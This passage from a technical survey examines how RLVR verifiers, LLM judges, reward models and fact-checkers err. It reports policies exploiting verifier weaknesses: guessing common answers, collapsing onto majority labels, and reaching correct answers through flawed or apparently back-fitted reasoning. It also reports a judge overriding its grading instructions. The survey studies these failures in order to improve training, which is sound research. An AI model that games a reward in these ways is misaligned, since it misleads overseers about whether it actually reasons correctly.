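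Reflection's later filter, which removed yes/no questions and unusually common answers, uses the answer key instead and needs no guessing model. Other builders have kept guessable formats because they are easy to check. The training data for DAPO, a widely used open recipe, consists of mathematics problems with whole-number answers. *Med-R1* (2025) trains a model to answer questions about medical images and rewards it for choosing the correct option letter from A, B, C or D.

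Wang and colleagues keep the guessable questions in training but remove the extra weight that GRPO gives to rare accepted responses. Their method, SignBalance, weights each accepted response by $c$ and each rejected one by $-c\,n^+/n^-$, where $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of accepted and rejected responses in the group, so the weights sum to zero. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on MATH with each method. On four benchmarks with a small set of possible answers, average accuracy was 43.1% with SignBalance and 38.5% with GRPO. On four open-answer benchmarks, the averages were 30.1% and 30.0%.

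These gains do not show that the model guesses less, because the benchmarks that improved reward correct guesses just as training did. Some of the differences are also small in absolute terms. On AMC, for example, the scores correspond to 9 versus 5 correct answers out of 83. SignBalance also still rewards a correct guess and removes only its extra weight.

If one answer dominates the key, SignBalance could strengthen the bias toward it. In a group with twelve "no" responses and four "yes" responses, GRPO pushes equally hard toward whichever answer is in the key, but SignBalance pushes three times as hard when that answer is "no" as when it is "yes". If the key has nine "no" answers for every "yes", the ratio of the total push toward "no" to the total push toward "yes" in such groups grows from 9 to 1 under GRPO to 27 to 1 under SignBalance.

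### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Filters are necessary because language models sometimes reach correct answers through bad arguments. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from the base model Qwen2.5-32B on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. In one, the model treated a rhombus as a square and still got the correct answer, 480. In another, it set up a determinant with wrong entries, skipped the calculation, and gave the correct answer, 104.

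A third problem asks about colorings of an octagon. The model counted 20, 40 and 46 valid colorings with two, three and four blue vertices. The right counts are 28, 56 and 22, which have the same sum, so its final answer was correct. This may have been luck, or the model may have seen the answer during training and written a derivation to fit it.

Wen and colleagues built a measure to exclude such cases. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of $K$ sampled responses has the right answer. CoT-Pass@K also requires a correct chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning written before the answer. If $C$ of $G$ responses have the right answer, and $D$ of those also have correct reasoning, then

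$$\text{Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-C}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}, \qquad \text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}.$$

For example, if 4 of 16 responses are right but only one of them is soundly argued, Pass@4 is 73% and CoT-Pass@4 is 25%.

The measure is relevant to a dispute about what models learn from RLVR. Earlier work found that base models catch up with their RLVR-trained versions on Pass@K when $K$ is large, which suggested that training only makes existing solutions more frequent. Wen and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RLVR-trained version. But on CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every $K$ up to 1,024. AIME answers are easy to guess at a high $K$ because they are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

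The advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model already solved the problems within a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes physics problems and free-form answers.

Wen and colleagues also offer a theorem on why a checker that sees only final answers can improve reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of a right answer after correct reasoning, $\beta$ the chance after incorrect reasoning, and $p_c$ the share of responses with correct reasoning. With large groups, GRPO gives correct reasoning an average advantage of

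$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$. The authors acknowledge that the condition can fail if a bias from pretraining happens to produce right answers.

The theorem comes close to that exception when most answers in the key are the same. On a question whose answer is "no", a policy that answers "no" after a bad argument is always right, so $\beta$ equals $\alpha$ and correct reasoning has no advantage. The theorem also compares correct reasoning with incorrect reasoning, but a policy can only choose whether to attempt the problem. In the opening example, attempting the problem gives the right answer 85% of the time, while always guessing the same answer is right 90% of the time.

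In the researchers' own training run, a reproduction of DAPO on about 17,000 problems, the share of correct answers that had correct reasoning rose steadily, so the reward did favor sound arguments on average. But after 180 steps the policy answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, and a substantial fraction of those responses still contained flawed reasoning. When every response in a group has the right answer, GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero, so it does not discourage the flawed ones.

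All of these results depend on how another model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, graded the reasoning. It is much smaller than the two models under comparison. It graded each chain three times, and the researchers reported results for chains that passed at least once, in a majority of gradings, and all three times. They also checked some of the hardest cases by hand, and they list the reliance on a model grader as a limitation.

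Repeated grading helps only against errors that vary between attempts. If the grader wrongly approves 20% of flawed chains at random, requiring three approvals lowers this rate to 0.8%. If it makes the same errors each time, the rate stays at 20%. The persistent gap on AIME is therefore good evidence that Pass@K overstates the base model's reasoning, but the size of the gap is less certain.

### Runs that settled on the majority label

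Classifiers collapsed onto the majority label long before language models did. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (2026) cites work from 2009 and 2016 on models that predict only the majority class under extreme imbalance, and a later finding that this class dominates the earliest training updates. There is little published evidence for RLVR with correct labels. Two reports describe a clear shift to the majority label, and only one gives detailed scores.

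*Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* describes a case in detail. Qwen3-4B was trained to predict from a discharge summary whether a patient would return to hospital, using 8,000 training examples and eight responses per prompt. 22% of patients returned, but without class balancing, the trained policy predicted readmission for only 6%.

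The main score was macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results. It was 0.620 before reinforcement learning, 0.586 after training without balancing, and 0.652 after training with balancing. Always predicting "no readmission" would score about 0.44, so the model trained without balancing had not collapsed completely, but it was worse than before training. An automatic score for how well the evidence supported the model's explanations was higher without balancing (0.080) than with it (0.057), because explanations of negative predictions are easier to support.

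Skewed labels alone did not cause this. On legal contracts, where the rarest class made up 11% of examples, the model scored slightly higher when trained without balancing (0.857) than with it (0.851). Before reinforcement learning, it already scored 0.817 on the contracts, far above its 0.620 on readmissions. This fits the calculation for the lopsided key, in which guessing raises the expected reward only when the policy's own evidence is weaker than the base rate, but a few data sets cannot establish the cause.

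The second report, an appendix to *Critique to Verify* (2025), describes using RLVR to train a verifier that labels solutions "True" or "False". About 75% of the training solutions were wrong, and the model quickly moved toward labeling everything "False". Sampling equal numbers of right and wrong solutions solved the problem. Because the model was being trained as a verifier, unbalanced labels in one training run could produce a biased judge for the next.

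A similar skew did less harm in a related experiment. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, trained Qwen2.5-7B both to solve mathematics problems and to judge solutions, most of which were wrong. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, where giving the same verdict every time would score 50%, the model's judgments were 74.9% accurate after training on a random sample and 78.6% accurate after training on a balanced one.

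Other researchers describe the risk mainly as a reason for changing the reward:

- In *VULPO* (2025), which trains models to find security flaws in code, a larger reward for correctly identified flaws counteracted a drift toward the easier answer, "not vulnerable". Too large a reward made detection worse.
- *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) adds reward for spotting errors because 86.86% of the sentences in its data carry the label "correct".
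- *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification* (2026) rewards the average of precision and recall on radiology reports. A policy that lists no disease still earns full marks for accuracy on every report that has none.

An answer key in which some answers are more common than others can also encourage models to guess details. *From SFT to RL* (2026), another paper on security flaws, warns that a model may name a common type of flaw, such as a buffer overflow, through faulty reasoning. In fact-checking, *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) rewards the model for citing the right evidence, partly to guard against guessed labels.

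Some runs changed the balance of errors without collapsing. In *OSReward* (2026), reinforcement learning made a lenient judge of computer-use agents better at catching failures but worse at recognizing successes, while its overall ability to tell them apart stayed about the same. The judge's supervised training had used equal numbers of success and failure labels. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) reports that a vulnerability detector trained with GRPO beat both its base model and a supervised version at every class ratio tested. It also tests models on pairs of a vulnerable function and its repaired version, and counts a pair only if the model classifies both correctly, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero.

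A model can also abandon its reasoning without shifting to the more common label. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, trained models at Meta to decide whether content broke a policy. When the reward depended only on the final label, the explanations before the "True" or "False" shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. The measured rate of factual errors also fell, but mainly because the shorter explanations made fewer factual statements.

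## Tests of LLM judges and reward models on fixed answers

A learned verifier, unlike an exact checker, can favor likely answers even if its answer key is balanced. Researchers test for this by giving a verifier a fixed set of answers known to be right or wrong, changing one part of the input, and counting how many verdicts change. These tests involve no training, so they can isolate causes that a training run would mix together.

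### Swapping the reference answer

Lee and colleagues took about 1,000 questions each from NaturalQuestions-Open, PopQA and SciQ, and 452 from FreshQA. SciQ covers science, PopQA consists largely of "who" questions, and FreshQA includes facts that change over time. For each question they made a swapped reference, then had GPT-4o write one answer to match each reference. One question asks how many University of California campuses there are. The original reference is 10 and the swapped one is 126, which gives four pairings:

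| Reference | Answer | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (original) | 10 | Correct |
| 10 (original) | 126 | Incorrect |
| 126 (swapped) | 126 | Correct |
| 126 (swapped) | 10 | Incorrect |

The accuracy gap is a judge's accuracy with the original references minus its accuracy with the swapped ones. Each reference comes with one matching and one non-matching answer, so J equals twice the accuracy minus one, which is zero at 50% accuracy.

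In a random swap, the new reference was another answer of the same type from the same question set, such as a different person or number. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" when the question was what makes up Iceland. The researchers tested thirteen judges (three GPT, three Llama and seven Qwen models) and kept only plausible swaps that none of them accepted as true.

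All thirteen models lost accuracy under random swaps on all four question sets. GPT-4o fell from 98.5% to 49.8% on SciQ and lost between 27 and 37 percentage points on the other sets. GPT-5 fell from 97.6% to 95.3% on SciQ and lost at most 2.8 points on any set. Plausible swaps reduced accuracy less, with GPT-4o losing 22 points on SciQ and 8 to 13 on the other sets. Larger models did not reliably do better, as Qwen-2.5-32B lost 30 points on NaturalQuestions-Open while the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B lost 24.

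The two error rates show that judges with similar accuracy can fail in different ways. These are the results for random swaps on SciQ, with the swapped reference in the prompt:

| Judge | Accepts the answer that matches the reference | Accepts the familiar answer, which does not match | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% | 0.00 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 14.7% | 16.1% | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.3% | 57.9% | −0.28 |
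| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.1% | 76.9% | −0.30 |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 92.7% | 76.0% | 0.17 |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 94.4% | 25.4% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% | 0.91 |

For nine of the thirteen judges, the more common error was to reject an answer that matched the unexpected reference. GPT-4o rejected both matching and familiar answers, about 86% of each. This would be expected if it accepted only answers that agreed with both the reference and its parametric knowledge, since the two conflicted on these questions. Its verdicts would therefore provide almost no signal as a reward here. Qwen-2.5-72B accepted the familiar answer more often than the matching one, so using its verdicts as a reward would push a policy toward it.

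Plausible swaps on SciQ reversed the balance of errors, with eleven of the thirteen judges more likely to accept the familiar answer than to reject the matching one. Qwen-2.5-72B accepted 97% of the matching answers but also 59% of the familiar ones. Some of that 59% reflects leniency towards similar answers, since the model accepted 31% of the plausible wrong answers even with the original reference. The other 28 or 29 points depend on which answer is familiar. Mistaken or outdated entries in a real answer key probably resemble plausible swaps more than random ones, so accepting the familiar answer may be the more common error in practice.

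### When a judge overrides the reference

The control mentioned earlier replaced the original reference with the judge's own answer, using only questions where the two differed. GPT-4o had 327 such questions in NaturalQuestions-Open. The accuracy gap on that set was close to zero for every judge.

In the control, however, the original reference contradicts the judge, and accuracy was about the same with both references. If every contradiction disrupted grading, accuracy should have been clearly higher with the new reference. The contradiction probably had little effect because models tend to get a question wrong when their knowledge is weak or more than one answer is defensible. In one example, the original reference was "separationism" and GPT-4o answered "secularism". The control therefore suggests that judges override a reference mainly when it contradicts something they have learned well.

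Two other comparisons support this. On FreshQA, the gap was small for facts that change quickly and larger for stable ones. For questions about people, the researchers also swapped in famous and obscure names as references, using Wikipedia page views to choose them. The gap was larger with famous names for every judge. A reference saying that Dwayne Johnson played the Elephant Man contradicts a lot of a judge's stored knowledge, while one with an obscure name contradicts much less. A famous name therefore has an advantage with these judges only when it is a likely answer to the particular question.

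Lee and colleagues tried to close GPT-4o's accuracy gap by changing the prompt. The table gives the gap on SciQ in percentage points:

| Prompt | Random swaps | Plausible swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Instruction to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Reasoning, with a majority vote over several attempts | 65.4 | 11.8 |

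The direct instruction helped on every question set but did not eliminate the gap on any of them. Reasoning improved results on plausible swaps and worsened them on random swaps on three of the four sets. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 the judge had overridden the reference in its written reasoning. In one, the reference gave Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect, that the answer should be Shere Khan, and that the candidate answer was therefore wrong.

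Models trained to reason at length did better than this prompt would suggest. Qwen-3-30B lost 49 points on SciQ's random swaps, while its "think" version lost 14. The versions differ in more than reasoning length, so the comparison does not show what caused the gap.

### Newer models as judges

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) studied conflicts between a model's knowledge and a passage in its prompt. They also tested GPT-4o as a judge by having it and human annotators grade 50 answers against reference answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the humans and 0.90 between the humans themselves.

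Among the disagreements, the researchers found cases where GPT-4o favored its own knowledge. In their example, a question about treating toothache at home came with a passage that recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The reference answer was "Yes", and the candidate answer repeated the passage. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. This verdict broke the grading instructions, but it may reflect safety training as much as factual knowledge.

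A later version of the paper adds that the problem may be worse in stronger models, citing GPT-5.2. The researchers inferred this from question answering and did not test GPT-5.2 as a judge. In one of their two main results, GPT-5.2 had to answer from a passage alone, and its accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its knowledge. A judge with this weakness would override the reference, as GPT-4o did. In the other, GPT-5.2 had to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, and a plausible contradiction cut its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%. A judge that relied too much on the prompt in this way would follow the reference instead.

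GPT-5's result is better evidence about judging, because Lee and colleagues tested judging directly and on far more questions. It shows that a judge can follow even absurd references almost all the time. It does not establish that GPT-5.2 or any later model does the same, because resistance to swapped references could change between versions.

### Judges without a reference

A judge without a reference answer has to work out whether a response is right. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges can do this on questions they cannot answer. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from the existing benchmark MT-Bench. Experts graded 1,200 responses from six models. Five of those models also served as judges, so the researchers knew which questions each judge had answered correctly.

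In one task, the judge saw a correct and an incorrect response and had to choose between them. It received no reference, its own answer as the reference, or one written by a human. The table shows kappa with the experts for three of the judges:

| Judge | Reference | Questions it answered correctly | Questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
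| GPT-4o | Human | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Human | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | None | 0.67 | −0.08 |
| Phi-4 | Its own answer | 0.88 | −0.08 |
| Phi-4 | Human | 0.91 | 0.75 |

With a human reference, GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.83 on the questions it had answered incorrectly, so most of the loss on those questions came from not having the right answer, rather than from their being harder to grade. But GPT-4o sometimes graded poorly even when it could answer the question. When it graded one response at a time without a reference, kappa was only 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others.

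*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) explains such results by treating the judge as a hidden solver, which grades a candidate by comparing it with the answer it would itself give. In a simple version, the judge accepts only candidates that match its own answer. Let $s$ be the probability that its answer is right and $k$ the number of possible answers. If its errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers, as the paper assumes, then

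$$\text{TPR} = s, \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{1-s}{k-1}.$$

With four options and $s = 0.4$, the FPR is 0.2 and J is 0.2. Now suppose instead that the judge gives the same familiar answer whenever it is wrong. If the policy submits that answer, the judge accepts it 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time, so J is −0.2. These are the rates assumed earlier for questions on which the usual answer is wrong. A judge that solves the question itself can therefore reward a familiar error without any explicit preference for likely answers.

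Researchers have found errors in both directions, as the hidden-solver model allows. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to accept wrong answers. Adding the reference answer changed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, and a comparison with human grades on a subset generally supported the changes. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project page from AICET, a group at the National University of Singapore, reports a similar pattern in programming. Fourteen models checked feedback on 366 faulty Python programs, and most accepted nearly all of it, right or wrong.

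A judge without a reference can also be too strict. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) reports that Claude Opus, when it had no reference, rejected 30.7% of correct answers to questions about research on perovskite solar cells. The answers depended on statistics from a particular body of data, which the judge could not check.

### What a reference fixes

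*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a judge on 500 pairs. With neither a reference answer nor background knowledge, the judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.645. Background knowledge raised it to 0.852, and a reference on its own raised it to 0.919, which is an increase in J from 0.29 to 0.84. Part of that gain comes from simple matching, because a correct answer repeats the reference. The paper concludes that a reference helps when only one answer is acceptable and does harm when the reference is one of many acceptable answers.

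A judge becomes too strict when its references omit acceptable answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a judge with references wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. A match with the reference was therefore good evidence that an answer was right, while a mismatch was weaker evidence that it was wrong. Training with incomplete references would reward the listed answers but not correct alternatives, which would favor the usual answer if it was the only one listed.

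Wrong references do more harm than missing ones. Krumdick and colleagues had people edit correct references so that the final answer was wrong. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the average kappa across the five judges was 0.69 with correct references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with wrong ones. References can also contain unintended errors. Of the 40 GPT-4-written references that came with the MT-Bench questions, 15 were wrong or reached the right answer through invalid reasoning.

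Some judges identified a planted error, overruled the reference and graded the response correctly. Lee and colleagues count this behavior as a failure because they instructed their judges to follow the reference. A judge that overrules references protects training from a bad answer key, but it also rejects correct answers that contradict what it has learned. Which effect is larger depends on how often the key is wrong when it disagrees with the judge.

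### Errors that judges share with the models they grade

A judge is most harmful as a reward when it accepts the errors that the policy tends to make. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 verifiers on answers from 15 models, without giving the verifiers reference answers. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but 83% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B.

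The paper's explanation is that weak generators contradict themselves and make other surface errors, which are easy to spot. A strong generator that makes an early mistake usually reasons consistently from it and produces a well-structured wrong solution. Problem difficulty may also contribute, because a strong generator's errors come mostly from hard problems, which the verifier is less likely to solve.

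More directly, Krumdick and colleagues found that judges, on average, wrongly accepted their own incorrect responses more often than those of other models. The difference was especially large when the judge had no reference or used its own answer as the reference, and a human reference reduced it. A judge would produce this pattern either by preferring its own style or by repeating the same mistake. A correct reference doesn't change the response's style, so its benefit suggests that at least some of the effect comes from repeated mistakes.

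Different models also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 wrong verdicts by a specialized decision model on HealthBench, a set of graded medical responses. Three LLM judges gave the same wrong verdicts 55.8% of the time, compared with 27.5% expected if errors were independent. This shows agreement between judges, not between a judge and a policy, and mistakes in the labels could account for part of it. Still, the overlap makes it less likely that replacing one judge with another would fix its errors.

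*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models the consequences for systems in which an answer must pass several verifiers. It gives each wrong answer its own probability of acceptance. Suppose that half of a generator's answers are right, that the verifiers accept all of these, and that they also accept a tenth of the wrong ones every time. However many of these verifiers the developer adds, the share of accepted answers that are right cannot exceed

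$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} \approx 91\%.$$

That figure of one tenth depends on the generator, so the paper argues that testers should measure false acceptance on the generator's own errors. Artificial errors or another model's errors may be much easier to detect.

Evidence that judges and policies share specific wrong answers is still limited. The results above show that models accept their own errors and well-argued errors more often. A direct test would record the judge's and the policy's answers to each question and check whether the judge accepts a wrong answer more often when it gave the same one.

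### Removing the question from a reward model

A reward model might score how convincing a solution looks without using the question. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models for this on mathematics problems. They removed the question, paired the solution with a different question, changed the numbers in the question, or removed parts of the solution. Then they measured how much the scores changed and how well the reward models still chose among several solutions.

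In one set of tests, Llama-3.2-1B wrote eight solutions to each problem and a reward model picked one. The table shows average accuracy over four benchmarks. The outcome reward model was trained on whether final answers were right, and the process reward model on individual steps.

| Reward model's input | Outcome model | Process model |
|---|---|---|
| Question and solution | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Solution only | 32.2% | 31.1% |
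| Solution with a different question | 24.0% | 23.2% |

Without selection, accuracy was 24.8%. Selecting answers with the outcome model raised accuracy by 10.4 points when the model was given the question and by 7.4 points when it was not, so about 70% of the gain did not require the question.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is internally consistent. But deleting the question may remove little information, because a solution usually repeats the problem's numbers and much of its wording. When the question was present, the scores clearly depended on it. Pairing solutions with a mismatched question eliminated the benefit of selection, and changing the numbers in the question altered the scores more than removing the question did, especially on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

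When the researchers kept only the final answer, the scores changed more than in any other truncation test, so the scores depended heavily on the written reasoning. These results do not show that reward models prefer likely final answers, but they do suggest that a coherent solution to a misread problem may score well if it repeats the misreading throughout.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested general reward models by replacing the prompt instead of deleting it. It scored responses from HelpSteer2, a collection of human-rated responses, under the original prompt and four random ones. For five of the models, 88% to 99% of responses scored highest with their own prompt, compared with 20% by chance. With a wrong prompt, the average score fell by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations. Rewriting the prompt as a related task also lowered the scores. These models' scores therefore depended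 on whether the response matched the prompt.

For the six main models, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in scores on HelpSteer2, while the human ratings showed almost no variation between prompts. Much of the models' between-prompt variation remained when one generic instruction replaced every prompt, so it must come partly from the responses, which resemble each other when they answer the same prompt. The models seem to give higher scores to some kinds of question regardless of the quality of the response.

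### Subtracting each prompt's average score

If those differences between prompts were only bias, subtracting each prompt's average score should improve the selection of good responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on 378 prompts from HelpSteer, with four human-rated responses to each. They kept the 454 highest-scoring responses, about 30% of the total. Then they repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of twelve separate responses to the same prompt.

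After the subtraction, the quality of the selected responses fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Before it, their selections averaged 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Quality also fell for two judges, by 0.10 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.22 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

The subtraction changes every score for a prompt by the same amount, so it cannot change how the responses to that prompt rank against each other. The whole loss comes from choosing responses to different prompts. The change in quality is the share of selected responses that the subtraction replaces, multiplied by the difference in average rating between the new responses and those they replace. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, this was

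$$0.50 \times (2.65 - 3.31) = -0.33.$$

Differences in score between prompts partly reflected differences in response quality. In HelpSteer, 26% of the variation in human ratings was between prompts, so some prompts had better responses than others. When one generic instruction replaced the prompts, the scores still clustered by original prompt, but the correlation between average scores and average human ratings fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15.

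The result may not hold for data such as HelpSteer2, where average human ratings barely differ between prompts. But the subtraction also made the selected responses worse on two other tasks. The share of selected responses that followed their instructions exactly fell by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six reward models. In news summarization, the selected summaries covered less of the expected content for five of the six models.

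A constant added to every score for a prompt cancels out in GRPO, so the finding matters mainly when developers use scores to choose training data from many prompts. The subtraction also cannot correct a preference for likely answers to a single question. If a reward model scores a familiar wrong answer above an unfamiliar right one, the wrong answer still scores higher after the same number is subtracted from both.

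### From fixed answers to training

A test on fixed answers measures how often a verifier accepts an error, but the effect on training also depends on how often the policy makes that error. The product of these two rates is the exposure. If a verifier accepts a strange answer 90% of the time but the policy gives it on only one prompt in 1,000, the exposure is 0.0009. If the verifier accepts a familiar error 30% of the time and the policy makes it on 20% of prompts, the exposure is 0.06, about 67 times as high. Familiar errors can therefore affect training from the first steps, while a verifier's tendency to accept empty responses has no effect until the policy produces one.

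Gupta and Joshi point out that nearly all published error rates come from fixed outputs, while a verifier used in training scores a policy whose outputs keep changing. They suggest that fixed tests may understate how often a policy finds errors it can exploit, but note that nobody has measured this directly in reinforcement learning. The fall in the true-negative rate from 0.68 to 0.17 comes from comparing different generators. A policy that improves during training might cause a similar fall, or it might make fewer errors of the kind the verifier misses.

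Verifiers can also reject correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier without references rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A fixed test with mostly easy problems would miss the high rejection rate on hard problems, which are the ones a policy still has to learn.

Fixed tests can also overstate a risk. Swapped references create a conflict on every question, while a good answer key may contradict the judge on only a few. On SciQ, GPT-4o's J was about zero when the reference contradicted the judge and about 0.97 otherwise. With those values, if 5% of references contradicted the judge, the average J would still be 0.92. Whether the policy got worse on the affected questions would depend on what it learned from the others, which no test of the judge alone can measure.

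Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then used preference training to produce two models, one from responses selected by raw scores and the other from responses selected by scores with the prompt average subtracted. The two sets of responses overlapped by only 30%, but neither model was detectably better than the other. Both won only 50% to 51% of comparisons against the model they started from. Because training had little measurable effect with either set, the experiment could not show whether the better selection would have helped.

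## Tests of fact-checkers with the evidence removed

A fact-checker should judge a claim by the evidence it receives. The claim-only test hides that evidence and measures how often the verdict is still right. If accuracy stays well above what the system would get by always giving the same verdict, the claim alone helps predict the correct verdict. The system may still use evidence when it has some, so researchers also change or delete the evidence and check whether the verdict changes.

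### The origin of the claim-only test

The test became known through FEVER, a fact-checking data set of 185,445 claims that annotators made by altering sentences from Wikipedia (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018, *FEVER*). In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, an early language model, to label these claims without seeing any evidence. BERT was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for giving every claim the same label, and was only 8 points behind a leading system that read the evidence.

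Much of this came from the wording of the claims. Annotators often created false claims by adding a negation, so 83% of the uses of "did not" and 90% of the uses of "yet to" in the training claims were in refuted ones.

Schuster and colleagues then tested whether systems given the evidence also relied on such cues. For each of 239 claim-evidence pairs, they wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence stating a contrary fact. Matching each claim with each piece of evidence gave four pairs, in which every claim appeared once with evidence that supported it and once with evidence that refuted it. A system that uses only the claim gets exactly half of these right. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on the ordinary FEVER pairs to 58.3% on the new ones, so it had been relying on the cues even when it had the evidence.

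Careful construction of a data set can remove most of the cue that lets a model judge claims without evidence. In *FEVEROUS* (2021), a later data set, a claim-only classifier reached 58%, against 56% for always choosing the most common label. By contrast, *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that on Liar-Plus, where the text accompanying a claim is not really evidence, a model did slightly better without that text (72.6%) than with it (70.5%).

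### Claim-only scores on four data sets

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) reports the comparison on four data sets. AVeriTeC contains political and social media claims, SciFact contains biomedical claims, and the other two contain climate claims. The last two columns of the table show accuracy for the same model and prompt with and without retrieved evidence.

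| Data set | Random label | Best claim-only system | Best system with retrieved evidence | Llama 70B, claim only | Llama 70B, retrieved evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 27.9% | 64.0% | 70.9% | 64.0% | 70.8% |
| SciFact | 33.4% | 47.0% | 70.2% | 47.0% | 47.3% |
| ClimateCheck | 34.9% | 61.8% | 39.7% | 53.9% | 34.5% |
| ClimateFEVER | 24.2% | 44.5% | 45.2% | 24.0% | 44.2% |

The best system with evidence had a large lead only on SciFact. On ClimateCheck the best claim-only system was far ahead, but it had trained on that data set and the systems with evidence had not. The Llama columns avoid this problem, and in them evidence still lowered accuracy by 19 points.

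A random label is a weak baseline when one label dominates. Nearly 60% of AVeriTeC's training claims are labelled "refuted", so always answering "refuted" would match or beat several of the trained claim-only systems. Usmanova and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1, which gives each label equal weight. A simple classifier based on word frequencies beat random labels on macro-F1 by 27 points on ClimateCheck, 15 on ClimateFEVER, 14 on AVeriTeC and 6 on SciFact. The classifier has no information about the world beyond its training claims, so these gains come from wording and topic.

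Llama 70B's low claim-only score on ClimateFEVER has a different cause. The model answered "refutes" for over 85% of the claims, although fewer than 20% had that label. A verifier with this bias would reject most true statements about the climate.

The researchers treat gaps of less than about 5 points in the table as noise. Two language models reviewed 40 of the errors and attributed 38% of them to mistaken or debatable labels.

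### Why evidence can lower accuracy

Usmanova and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 AVeriTeC claims, using the same prompt with three kinds of input. It was right on 51 (81.0%) with the claim alone, 24 (38.1%) with retrieved evidence, and 55 (87.3%) with evidence that human annotators had chosen. The researchers conclude that poor retrieval is the main bottleneck.

Part of the fall to 38.1% may also reflect correct behavior. The prompt for this data set allows a verdict of "not enough evidence". A faithful fact-checker should choose that verdict when retrieval misses the relevant page, but the scoring will usually count it as wrong. Accuracy on such a benchmark can therefore favor a less faithful system that ignores the useless pages and answers from memory.

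Even good evidence sometimes improves accuracy only slightly. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) gave five open models the annotators' own evidence. This raised accuracy by 14 to 20 points on FEVEROUS, but by only 1 to 8 points on the supported and refuted claims of ClimateFEVER. Llama-3.1-70B went from 83% to 84% on those claims, so its final score alone does not show whether it had read the evidence.

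### Deleting the evidence that a system cites

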